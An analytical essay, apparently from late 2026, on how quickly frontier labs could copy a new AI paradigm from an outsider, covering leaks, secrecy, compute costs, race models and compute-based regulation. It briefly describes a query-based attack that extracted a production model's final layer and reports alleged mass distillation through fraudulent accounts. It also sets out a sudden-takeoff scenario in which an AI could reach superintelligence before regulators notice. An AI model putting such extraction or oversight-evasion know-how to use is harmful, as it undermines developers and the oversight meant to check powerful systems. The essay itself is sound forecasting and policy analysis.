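These figures make copying look faster than it was, because the followers had a head start. DeepSeek had published its group-comparison algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and Google had already built AlphaProof. OpenAI had also kept its work private for some time before the launch. Reuters reported on Q*, an internal forerunner of o1, in November 2023, 14 months before R1 came out.

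After DeepSeek published its method, reproducing it at small scale took days. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley used it to train a 3-billion-parameter model to solve a number puzzle for less than $30 in compute.

DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American chart within a week of R1's release, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. OpenAI was no longer the only company with the method, but it kept its customers, and it had announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1. Its head start of a few months let it sell reasoning models first but was too short to leave the other large companies behind.

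### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but people can use a closed model only through its developer's service. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is the most regular measure of how fast followers catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts this lag from the first day a public closed model reached the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

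Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a figure for a single date depends partly on when models are released. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging, and found a lag of about four months on its general index between January and May 2026.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute used its own tests and estimated that two slightly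 older open models were 4 to 7 months behind. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

The estimated lag of open models can depend as much on the test as on the model. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more accurate. Raschka estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024, which would put it level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. But on a composite score from SemiAnalysis, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

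All these figures also start from the public release of a closed model, so they understate how far followers are behind the stronger models that labs have in private. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI was using an internal model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. The leaders also keep improving, and Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

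### Why a new paradigm might take longer, or less time

The open-weight lag measures how quickly companies match one LLM with another. The followers already have transformers, suitable software and engineers who have trained similar models. They know from benchmarks when they have caught up. They can also query the leader's model and train on its answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

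If the outsider sold no product, a frontier lab copying its secret brain-like system would have no model to query. The lab might also have to start without standard software, known settings or anyone who had built such a system before. Reasoning models, by contrast, were quick to copy partly because developers could add reinforcement learning to LLMs they had already trained.

A study of older industries suggests that copying unfamiliar products can be slow. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner examined 48 new products, mostly in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitating a product took about 70% as long as developing the original and cost about 65% as much. If the 70% figure held for AI, a lab would need about two years to copy a method that took an outsider three years to develop.

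There are also reasons to expect a frontier lab to be faster than the open-weight developers. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies, and American export rules limit the chips they can buy. A frontier lab copying a start-up would have more resources than the start-up. If the method needed as little compute as Byrnes guesses, the lab could run hundreds of versions at once and learn the result of each within weeks. It could have a working copy in that time if the recipe were published, but otherwise it might not know what to run, however many chips it had.

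### How ideas leave a company

The most useful knowledge usually leaves a lab with departing employees. California has barred most non-compete agreements since 1872, and since 2024 the ban has also covered agreements signed in other states. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationally, but a court blocked the rule in August 2024 and the agency dropped its appeal a year later.

Michigan also refused to enforce non-competes until 1985, when legislators made them enforceable, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to follow inventors before and after the change in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). Moves between employers fell by about 8% compared with other states that did not enforce non-competes. The fall was roughly twice as large for narrow specialists, the people a lab would most want to hire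 from a group with an unusual method.

Trade-secret law still applies to people who change jobs in California, but it protects documents better than know-how. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had taken its secrets by recruiting its staff. The final version of the complaint concerned a presentation that xAI engineer Xuechen Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted to know what Li knew. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good in June 2026. She found no sign that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, and said employers routinely ask candidates about past work. OpenAI says Li never worked there. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

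In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Over about a year, he had copied confidential documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. A lab that wanted an outsider's method would seldom need to risk prosecution, because American law allows a company to work out a secret independently or learn it by taking apart a product it has lawfully obtained.

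Outsiders can learn some details of a product's design even through a paid service. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sent carefully chosen requests to two of OpenAI's older models and recovered their entire final layer for less than $20. They learned the width of the networks but nothing about how OpenAI had trained the models.

A sudden stop in publishing can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. An AI lab could watch for the same pattern among academics who had published regularly on one learning method, though most researchers who stop publishing on a subject have moved on to another.

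### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A competitor may make substantial progress knowing only that something is possible. A dispute that began in September 2026 involves this kind of knowledge, though the two sides disagree about how much more OpenAI knew.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of several LLMs. Their breakthrough, which Willison dates to 15 August in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, was to show that the flow of a fluid without viscosity, described by the Euler equations, can break down under a smooth outside force.

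They wanted to write up the proof properly before announcing it, but the news got out. Buckmaster says he heard the rumour from a colleague, who had got it from an analyst in Britain. By then, people were saying that Anthropic had solved a major open problem.

OpenAI reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it heard on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumour was wrong, at least as a description of what Buckmaster and Alpöge had done. OpenAI was already training an unusually strong model, and the rumour helped persuade it to try that model on all the open Millennium problems. It assigned different groups of AI agents to every official version of the Navier–Stokes question, including the ones with an outside force.

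About 100 agents first solved the version of the Euler problem with no outside force, in around 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, told them about the Euler result and passed useful findings between groups. On 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began, a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof that a smooth outside force can cause a breakdown. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

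According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and then took up their method. He says hardly anyone else was trying the approach with an outside force, and he doubts that a model given only the problem statement would choose it within days. He also says he doesn't know what the model did or whether it had learned from his data. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, acknowledged that the Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method but denied that the pair's work had influenced it. He said OpenAI had solved the Euler problem with a totally different method.

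OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. But according to a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, it is impossible that Buckmaster's prompts from the two months before the proof had any influence. The shared method also has a public source. Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine, and OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet. The two sides also give different accounts of their talks about credit. Bubeck denies trying to deprive Alpöge of recognition, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

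Who deserves credit is unresolved. If OpenAI's account is right, an inaccurate rumour was enough to start a successful search. If Buckmaster is right that OpenAI also knew which route he was taking, one sentence could have conveyed that. On either account, two people trying to be discreet kept their breakthrough from a competitor for about two and a half weeks, and the competitor needed only four days to produce its own result.

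A new learning method would be harder to reproduce from a rumour. OpenAI's agents had an exact question, published work to build on and a way to check the answer by computer. The rumour also may not have been decisive, because OpenAI wanted to test a new model on hard problems anyway.

A rumour can still change which ideas are worth testing. In the earlier example of 300 ideas, none was worth a $10 million test. If a lab learned that one of a particular 30 had worked for someone else, each of those would have a one in 30 chance of being the $2 billion method, and an expected value of about $67 million. Testing all 30 would cost $300 million, far less than the method is worth. This only helps a lab that can list the 30 ideas, which might not be possible for a theory of the cortex.

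### Outsiders who keep quiet

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best-known test of how much a well-funded start-up can hide. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 and said it would release nothing before it built a safe superintelligence. SSI published no research for the next two years, and for a long time its website had little more than a mission statement and job ads, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026).

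SSI's investors did not insist on seeing a product. The company was worth about $5 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees, and $32 billion by April 2025, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). Sutskever's record at Google and OpenAI presumably counted for a lot, and a founder without it would have had to show investors much more.

SSI had to be more open when it needed far more compute. In July 2026 Nvidia made what the companies called a substantial investment, after SSI gave it a rare look at the research. The companies did not disclose the amount, but *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) puts it at $5 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI planned to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. Sutskever said publicly that the company had research worth scaling up. Anyone at a frontier lab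 could take that as a sign of progress, though founders say such things when they raise money.

More hints followed in August. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in SSI, wrote that he had been given access to a new model and called it the most important release of the year. He didn't name the developer. Another commentator repeated an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI, which had raised $7 billion by then, might be about to reveal a product.

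A competitor could have learned from all this who the founders and chip suppliers were, roughly when the research became ready to scale up, and possibly what problem SSI was working on. Sutskever had also said in interviews that today's models generalise much worse than people do. But the method had not become public after more than two years. It is hard to say how impressive this is, because outsiders don't know when SSI found something worth hiding. Some competitors may also know more than the public does, because Gross moved to Meta in 2025 and Alphabet, which owns shares in SSI, supplied most of SSI's chips before Nvidia's investment.

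A group that needs little money has much less to disclose. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years and told almost nobody. He had a university salary, needed no equipment, and kept publishing small papers on other subjects so that nobody would wonder what he was doing. His secrecy also meant that few people could check the proof before he announced it in 1993. A reviewer then found a serious gap, which took Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor about a year to repair.

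A few AI researchers could work in the same way if their experiments needed only a handful of rented chips. They would also lack outside criticism, and might spend years on a method that a knowledgeable colleague could have shown to be flawed. Academics would have to give up the publications their careers depend on, so people who hope to profit from the method, or who think it too dangerous to publish, are more likely to keep it secret.

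### How long a secret lasts

Nobody appears to have directly measured how long AI secrets last, since labs would have to reveal when they made discoveries they were still hiding. The best comparison comes from Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), a survey of 100 American companies. On average, competitors learned of a company's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They usually knew in some detail how a new product or process worked within about a year of its development.

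AI researchers change jobs often and many live in the same few cities, so their secrets may leak faster. OpenAI said far less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3, yet competitors took no longer to match it. Google announced a model of similar ability nine months after GPT-4's release, and Anthropic released one after about a year. AI21 had needed 15 months to produce a model of GPT-3's size. This comparison may understate how much secrecy slows copying, because the industry had much more money and many more chips by 2023.

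The number of people who know a secret should matter a great deal. If each of n people reveals it at an average rate of λ times a year, and others rediscover it at a rate of ρ times a year, its expected lifetime in years is

1 ÷ (nλ + ρ).

With the invented values of 5% a year for λ and 20% a year for ρ, the results are:

| People who know | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 years |
| 40 | 5.5 months |
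| 400 | 18 days |

SSI seems to have kept its method secret for longer than the formula predicts. If an average of 30 people knew the method for two years, the formula would predict about three leaks and only a 5% chance of none. Careful hiring may explain the difference, as may telling most employees only part of the method. Leaks that reached a competitor but never became public would also make SSI's record look better than it was. The values also fit some kinds of information better than others. Buckmaster and Alpöge's case suggests that news of a success can get out within weeks, while a full recipe can stay private much longer.

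For the four-person group in the table, half the risk comes from rediscovery, which discretion cannot prevent. That risk would be small if almost nobody else were looking for the method, but it would grow if the labs set large numbers of AI agents to search for new learning methods. If the rate of rediscovery rose to once a year on average, the group could expect to keep its secret for about ten months.

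## Whether an outsider could get ahead before a lab responds

Steven Byrnes estimates that getting from the first promising version of a new paradigm to superintelligence would take 0 to 2 years and 0 to 30 person-years of research, which would leave a lab very little time to respond. For comparison, his *Foom & Doom 1* cites *AI 2027*, a forecast in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, as allowing millions of person-years for the same stage.

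### Why Byrnes expects so little work to remain

Byrnes thinks that once researchers had the outline of the brain's learning method, they could look up the details in what he calls a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers. They could then go past human level without needing the AI to redesign itself, by adding neurons, speeding the system up, and making copies that share what they learn.

Someone who shares Christiano's view might object that developers would use these tricks earlier, to make up for the weaknesses of an unfinished system. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs an obstacle that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

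He doesn't expect anyone to get advance warning from an early product either. A group that uses few chips needs little revenue, and its engineers would rather improve the system than prepare it for customers. In a 2026 interview he compared parts of the new paradigm to a rocket's heat tiles, which don't help anyone build a better aeroplane.

Greenblatt's objections led Byrnes to look into how LLMs had improved. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which draws partly on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, not counting the switch to well-tuned transformers. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to engineering that keeps ever larger clusters busy.

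For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. A recent small model called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600.

If a new paradigm followed the same pattern, its first well-tuned version would need at most about ten times as much compute as a version with years of refinement. Byrnes adds that a brain-like system would not rely on carefully chosen data, and that researchers could try ideas faster because training would take little compute. His argument for a sudden takeoff uses the view, which he loosely associates with Christiano, that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow.

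Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly, is not an expert on training LLMs, and doesn't regard the comparison as strong evidence. His figure of less than ten also leaves out reinforcement learning and tool use, because their benefits are hard to express as savings in compute. LLMs needed years of work on both before they could do research, and a brain-like system might need some equivalent.

### How much compute an early version would need

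Greenblatt thinks an early version of the new paradigm might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, though it would already beat people at some tasks. Reducing the compute to the brain's level would take a while, and until then only someone with a large cluster could train the system. So he expects large clusters to produce a system that matches top experts more than a year before a gaming card could.

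We can put rough prices on the two views. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the October price of renting an H100, a common Nvidia chip. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to do more than today's LLMs with a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or 2 × 10^22 operations. At 35% of the chips' peak speed, that would cost about $44,000. A commenter on Byrnes's post put a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. A thousand times that many would cost about $660 million, or $200 million at the lower price the commenter assumed.

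These estimates differ by a factor of 15,000 in compute. How long small machines would take to catch up depends on how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues earlier estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, which would mean almost nine years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, estimates that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, which would mean 2.3 to 3.5 years. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy objected that a few unusually wasteful models produced most of this result. Even the fastest rate supports Greenblatt's "more than a year", provided that an early version really is so inefficient.

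Greenblatt's figure of 30 to 300 times more compute for passing through the human range in Go is higher than one training run would suggest. Between hours 15 and 40 of that run, a version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best, while its total training compute grew less than threefold. Greenblatt thinks a single run makes progress look too fast, partly because the final version was larger and trained for much longer.

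He expects AI in general to improve more slowly than Go programs did when it reaches the level of top experts, by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. The distance he considered in Go, from skilled to strongly superhuman play, was about 5.5 standard deviations. If the slower rate applied throughout, the system would need

10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 38,000

times as much compute. Starting from Byrnes's $44,000, a factor of 300 would bring the cost to $13 million, which plenty of start-ups could pay. A factor of 38,000 would bring it to about $1.7 billion, more than Discovery Loop has raised.

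Byrnes cites AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, to support his view, because going from skilled to superhuman play took very little extra research. He and Greenblatt could both be right about Go, since Byrnes is talking about researchers' time and Greenblatt about compute. Their disagreement matters most for the first working version. Almost any outsider could train it for tens of thousands of dollars, but academics could not afford hundreds of millions.

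### A worked race

Suppose a lab takes 3 months to notice an outsider's result, 3 to decide that it matters, 6 to obtain the method and 3 to scale it up. These values are invented. The response time is

3 + 3 + 6 + 3 = 15 months.

A lab that takes 15 months to respond would be ready 9 months before an outsider that needs 24 months to exploit the method, but 9 months after one that needs only 6. If the outsider that needs 24 months keeps its result secret for the first 12, the lab would be ready at month 27, which is 3 months late.

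| Change to the first case | Response time (months) | Lead time (months) | Result for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 24 | 9 months early |
| Deciding takes twice as long | 18 | 24 | 6 months early |
| Obtaining the method takes twice as long | 21 | 24 | 3 months early |
| The outsider keeps the result secret for a year | 27 | 24 | 3 months late |
| The lead time is half as long | 15 | 12 | 3 months late |

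The lab would still respond in time if any one step took twice as long, but not if the lead time were halved. People also disagree most about the lead time. Byrnes's range goes down to zero, while Greenblatt expects the transition to take long enough for the largest clusters to matter.

Byrnes's estimate of the remaining work can also be turned into a lead time, if we assume that a team can divide the work evenly:

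lead time in months = 12 × person-years of work ÷ number of people.

Three academics would need ten years to do 30 person-years of work. They would finish before a lab with a 15-month response time only if less than 3.75 person-years remained. A company with 43 people, the size of Discovery Loop, could do all 30 in about 8 months. Real teams don't divide research so neatly, but on Byrnes's own figures a well-funded start-up is more likely to finish before a lab responds than the academics he mainly has in mind.

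His two-year limit also starts later than the lead time in the example race. He counts from when the method stops looking irrelevant, which may be years after the outsider's first important result. A lab that can't be persuaded earlier has to obtain the method and scale it up in the time left. Those two steps take 9 months in the example. If the time left is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 months, the lab succeeds 62.5% of the time. If the outsider has published everything and the lab needs only one month, the lab succeeds 96% of the time.

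### What the record says about each step

Nobody appears to have measured all four steps for a single AI method, but past cases give a rough range for each.

| Step | Invented value | A fast case | A slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 months | Days, if the outsider posts a paper | More than 2 years, if the outsider is as quiet as SSI |
| Decide | 3 months | About 2 months, for Google to announce a chatbot after ChatGPT | Almost 3 years, for Google to act on Meena |
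| Obtain | 6 months | Days, for a small copy of DeepSeek's published method | About 2 years, if copying takes 70% as long as a three-year project |
| Scale up | 3 months | Weeks, for a small model | About 15 months, for AI21 to match GPT-3's size |

In the fast cases, a lab's response would take about three months in total, which would beat even an outsider with a six-month lead time. Competitors copied reasoning models quickly, which supports this estimate, but they already had LLMs to build on and learned of the advance immediately from OpenAI's announcement.

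Adding up all the slow cases would give an unrealistically long total, because a lab is rarely slow at every step. But a lab that needed two years to work out a secret method would miss a 24-month deadline even if it did everything else in a week. Scaling up is the step least likely to delay a frontier lab that much, because such a lab is much larger than AI21 was and already has the chips.

The evidence therefore suggests that labs would take a few months to respond to a public method that builds on LLMs, and possibly several years to respond to a secret method that doesn't. The invented total of 15 months is reasonable for something in between, such as a world model from a start-up that publishes some of its work.

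### What a billion dollars buys

Money affects the race mainly through compute. Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined third-quarter spending at more than $210 billion. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion about every 13 hours.

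The comparison exaggerates the labs' advantage, because capital spending includes buildings and equipment that have nothing to do with research, and much of the computing power goes to customers. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is a better guide. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, Discovery Loop's money would have lasted 11 days.

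If Discovery Loop spent its whole $1.2 billion on renting H100s at the October price, it could keep about 50,000 of them for a year. That is enough for about 27 training runs the size of GPT-4's, at $44 million each. A well-funded start-up can therefore test a new method at a scale that only a few companies could manage in 2022, but it can't match the computing power the leading labs have now. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

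A start-up also has to find chips to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026, and that chips for rent at short notice had sold out. An outsider who made a breakthrough that spring might have had to wait months for a large cluster. The shortage seems to have eased since then, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

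All this matters much less if the method needs little compute. At $660 million per training run, Discovery Loop could afford one run, while Anthropic's spending in one quarter would pay for 15. At $44,000 per run, Discovery Loop could afford 27,000 and Anthropic more than 200,000, but neither would have that many good ideas to test. The lab would still have more researchers and more chips to run the finished system on, but the outsider wouldn't have to wait for money or data centres.

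Another commenter on Byrnes's post gave an estimate between these extremes. They argued that the brain's strength is the communication between its neurons, and that matching it would take about 5,000 modern chips, a figure they got from a chatbot and hadn't checked. Renting that many chips for two weeks would cost about $4.6 million, which is too much for most academics but affordable for nearly all of the well-funded start-ups.

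### AI research agents speed up both sides

AI agents are already more than the research tools Byrnes expected LLMs to remain. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact share.

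If all 10,000 agents in the group that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. Even if an agent got only a tenth as much done in an hour as a researcher, OpenAI would have done 44 person-years of research in less than four days. That is more than Byrnes's highest estimate of the work needed to get from a promising new paradigm to superintelligence. Developing a new learning method would probably take longer than this suggests. Agents can check a proof by computer, but they have to train a model to find out whether a learning method works, and some experiments can't start until others have finished.

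Anthropic's 26% would have a smaller effect. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

Agents can't speed up everything in the worked race. They can read papers, reproduce results and run experiments, but managers still have to decide whether to move chips away from a successful product. Suppose agents make both the outsider's work and the lab's work s times as fast, except for the 3 months the lab takes to decide. Then

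response time = 3 + 12 ÷ s, and lead time = 24 ÷ s.

| Speed-up (s) | Lab's response time (months) | Outsider's lead time (months) | Result for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 24 | 9 months early |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 3 months early |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | A tie |
| 8 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 months late |

The same improvement in research speed therefore helps the outsider more, because the lab's slow decision takes up a growing share of the time available. The lab could offset this with better agents. If the outsider worked 4 times as fast and the lab 8 times as fast, the lab would need 4.5 months and would respond in time. But an outsider that needed less than 3 months would win however good the lab's agents were, unless the lab also decided faster.

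A frontier lab has better agents because it can use its newest models before releasing them, and it has far more chips to run them on. But outsiders aren't far behind, since anyone can pay to use the leading public models, and the best open-weight ones are only months behind those. If an agent costs $5 an hour to run, which is only a guess, an effort the size of OpenAI's would cost at most $4.4 million. A research start-up could pay for that, while an academic could only afford a few hundred agents or a few hours of use.

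Discovery Loop shows how quickly a new company can now get started. Dean says that within days of its launch the company had built its own system for managing code, storage and experiments. By early December, he says, it was running experiments on a scale comparable to that of much larger organisations. If his claim about his staff's productivity is right, 43 people could do the work of 430, though he has an obvious interest in making that claim.

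An outsider that uses a frontier lab's agents depends on a competitor. The lab can raise prices or close the account, and its terms of service may forbid customers from using the agents to build a competing model. The outsider also sends its ideas to the lab's computers with every request. The lab may have promised not to look at them, but Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI shows how hard it is to settle afterwards whether such data had any influence. A cautious group could instead run an open-weight model on rented chips, though the agent would be somewhat weaker.

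### A lab could make the jump itself

Even if the lab responds before an outsider gets ahead, AI progress may still be sudden, because the lab already has enough chips to use the method on an enormous scale.

If the method were a thousand times as efficient as an LLM, the lab could benefit as much as if it had a thousand times the compute, without buying any more. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, a thousandfold increase would take Anthropic about five years and OpenAI more than six. The lab might get the same gain within months of learning to run the method.

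The number of copies could jump too. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card could run a human-level AI, an inventor with ten H100s could run at least ten, and the chips that Broadcom shipped in one quarter could run at least 2 million. Byrnes thinks a million copies working together at high speed would amount to superintelligence. By this reasoning, the jump would be larger if a lab absorbed the method than if the inventor kept it.

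Greenblatt expects a more gradual path, but he accepts that scaling up could be quick if the data centres built for LLMs were available. The early version he describes needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute and would suit those data centres well. The jump might also be larger if the new method gained more from scale than LLMs do, just as the transformer gained more than earlier networks. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such methods could support an argument either for or against an explosive software-driven acceleration, depending on one's other assumptions.

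Several things could slow a lab down. Its chips might not suit the method, its customers would still expect service, and its engineers would need time to learn how the new system behaves. The lab could also choose to go slowly. Byrnes thinks a group that was far ahead and kept its algorithm secret could use part of its lead for tests and safety work, but he expects this to gain months at best. If four labs adopted the method at about the same time, as happened with reasoning models, none would have much of a lead to use.

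So gradual progress requires more than labs absorbing the new paradigm. Early versions would have to be useful enough to sell but too weak or expensive to transform the world, and stay that way long enough for people to adapt. Greenblatt's argument that early versions would be inefficient gives a reason to expect this, but the labs' wealth and alertness do not.

### Laws that count compute and revenue

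Who holds the method also determines which laws apply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish certain information when they release such a model. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally.

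The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission also uses 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose.

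At the October rental price, a training run that reached California's limit would cost about $220 million, and one that reached the EU's would cost about $22 million. A start-up with a billion dollars could exceed both limits. But California's additional duties depend on revenue, which doesn't include money from investors, so the start-up could avoid them even if it had the most capable model in the world.

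The system Byrnes imagines would use 2 × 10^22 operations, which is a five-thousandth of California's threshold and a five-hundredth of the EU's. Greenblatt's early version would use about 3 × 10^26 operations and exceed both thresholds. So they also disagree, in effect, about whether regulators would get any notice under these laws.

A large lab that absorbed the method would be easier to oversee than an outsider. It already has safety staff, contacts with regulators and published promises it could be held to, and its employees would be more likely to know where to report a concern. But California's main duties apply to models above the compute limit, and a lab could train a dangerously capable model with far less compute. The lab would probably pass the limit soon afterwards, when it scaled the method up, but the most important change might already have happened by then.

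Limits low enough to catch Byrnes's system would also cover a huge number of harmless projects, since anyone with $44,000 could do a run of that size. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate researchers who play with toy models and publish the results that discussing it is a waste of time. A rule based on what a system can do would fit the problem better, but officials would need a way to learn that the system existed.

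The EU AI Act already partly allows for this. The Commission can decide that a model poses a systemic risk even if its training used less than 10^25 operations, including after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. However, the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a developer puts a model on the market, and Byrnes expects the new AI to reach superintelligence before anyone sells it.
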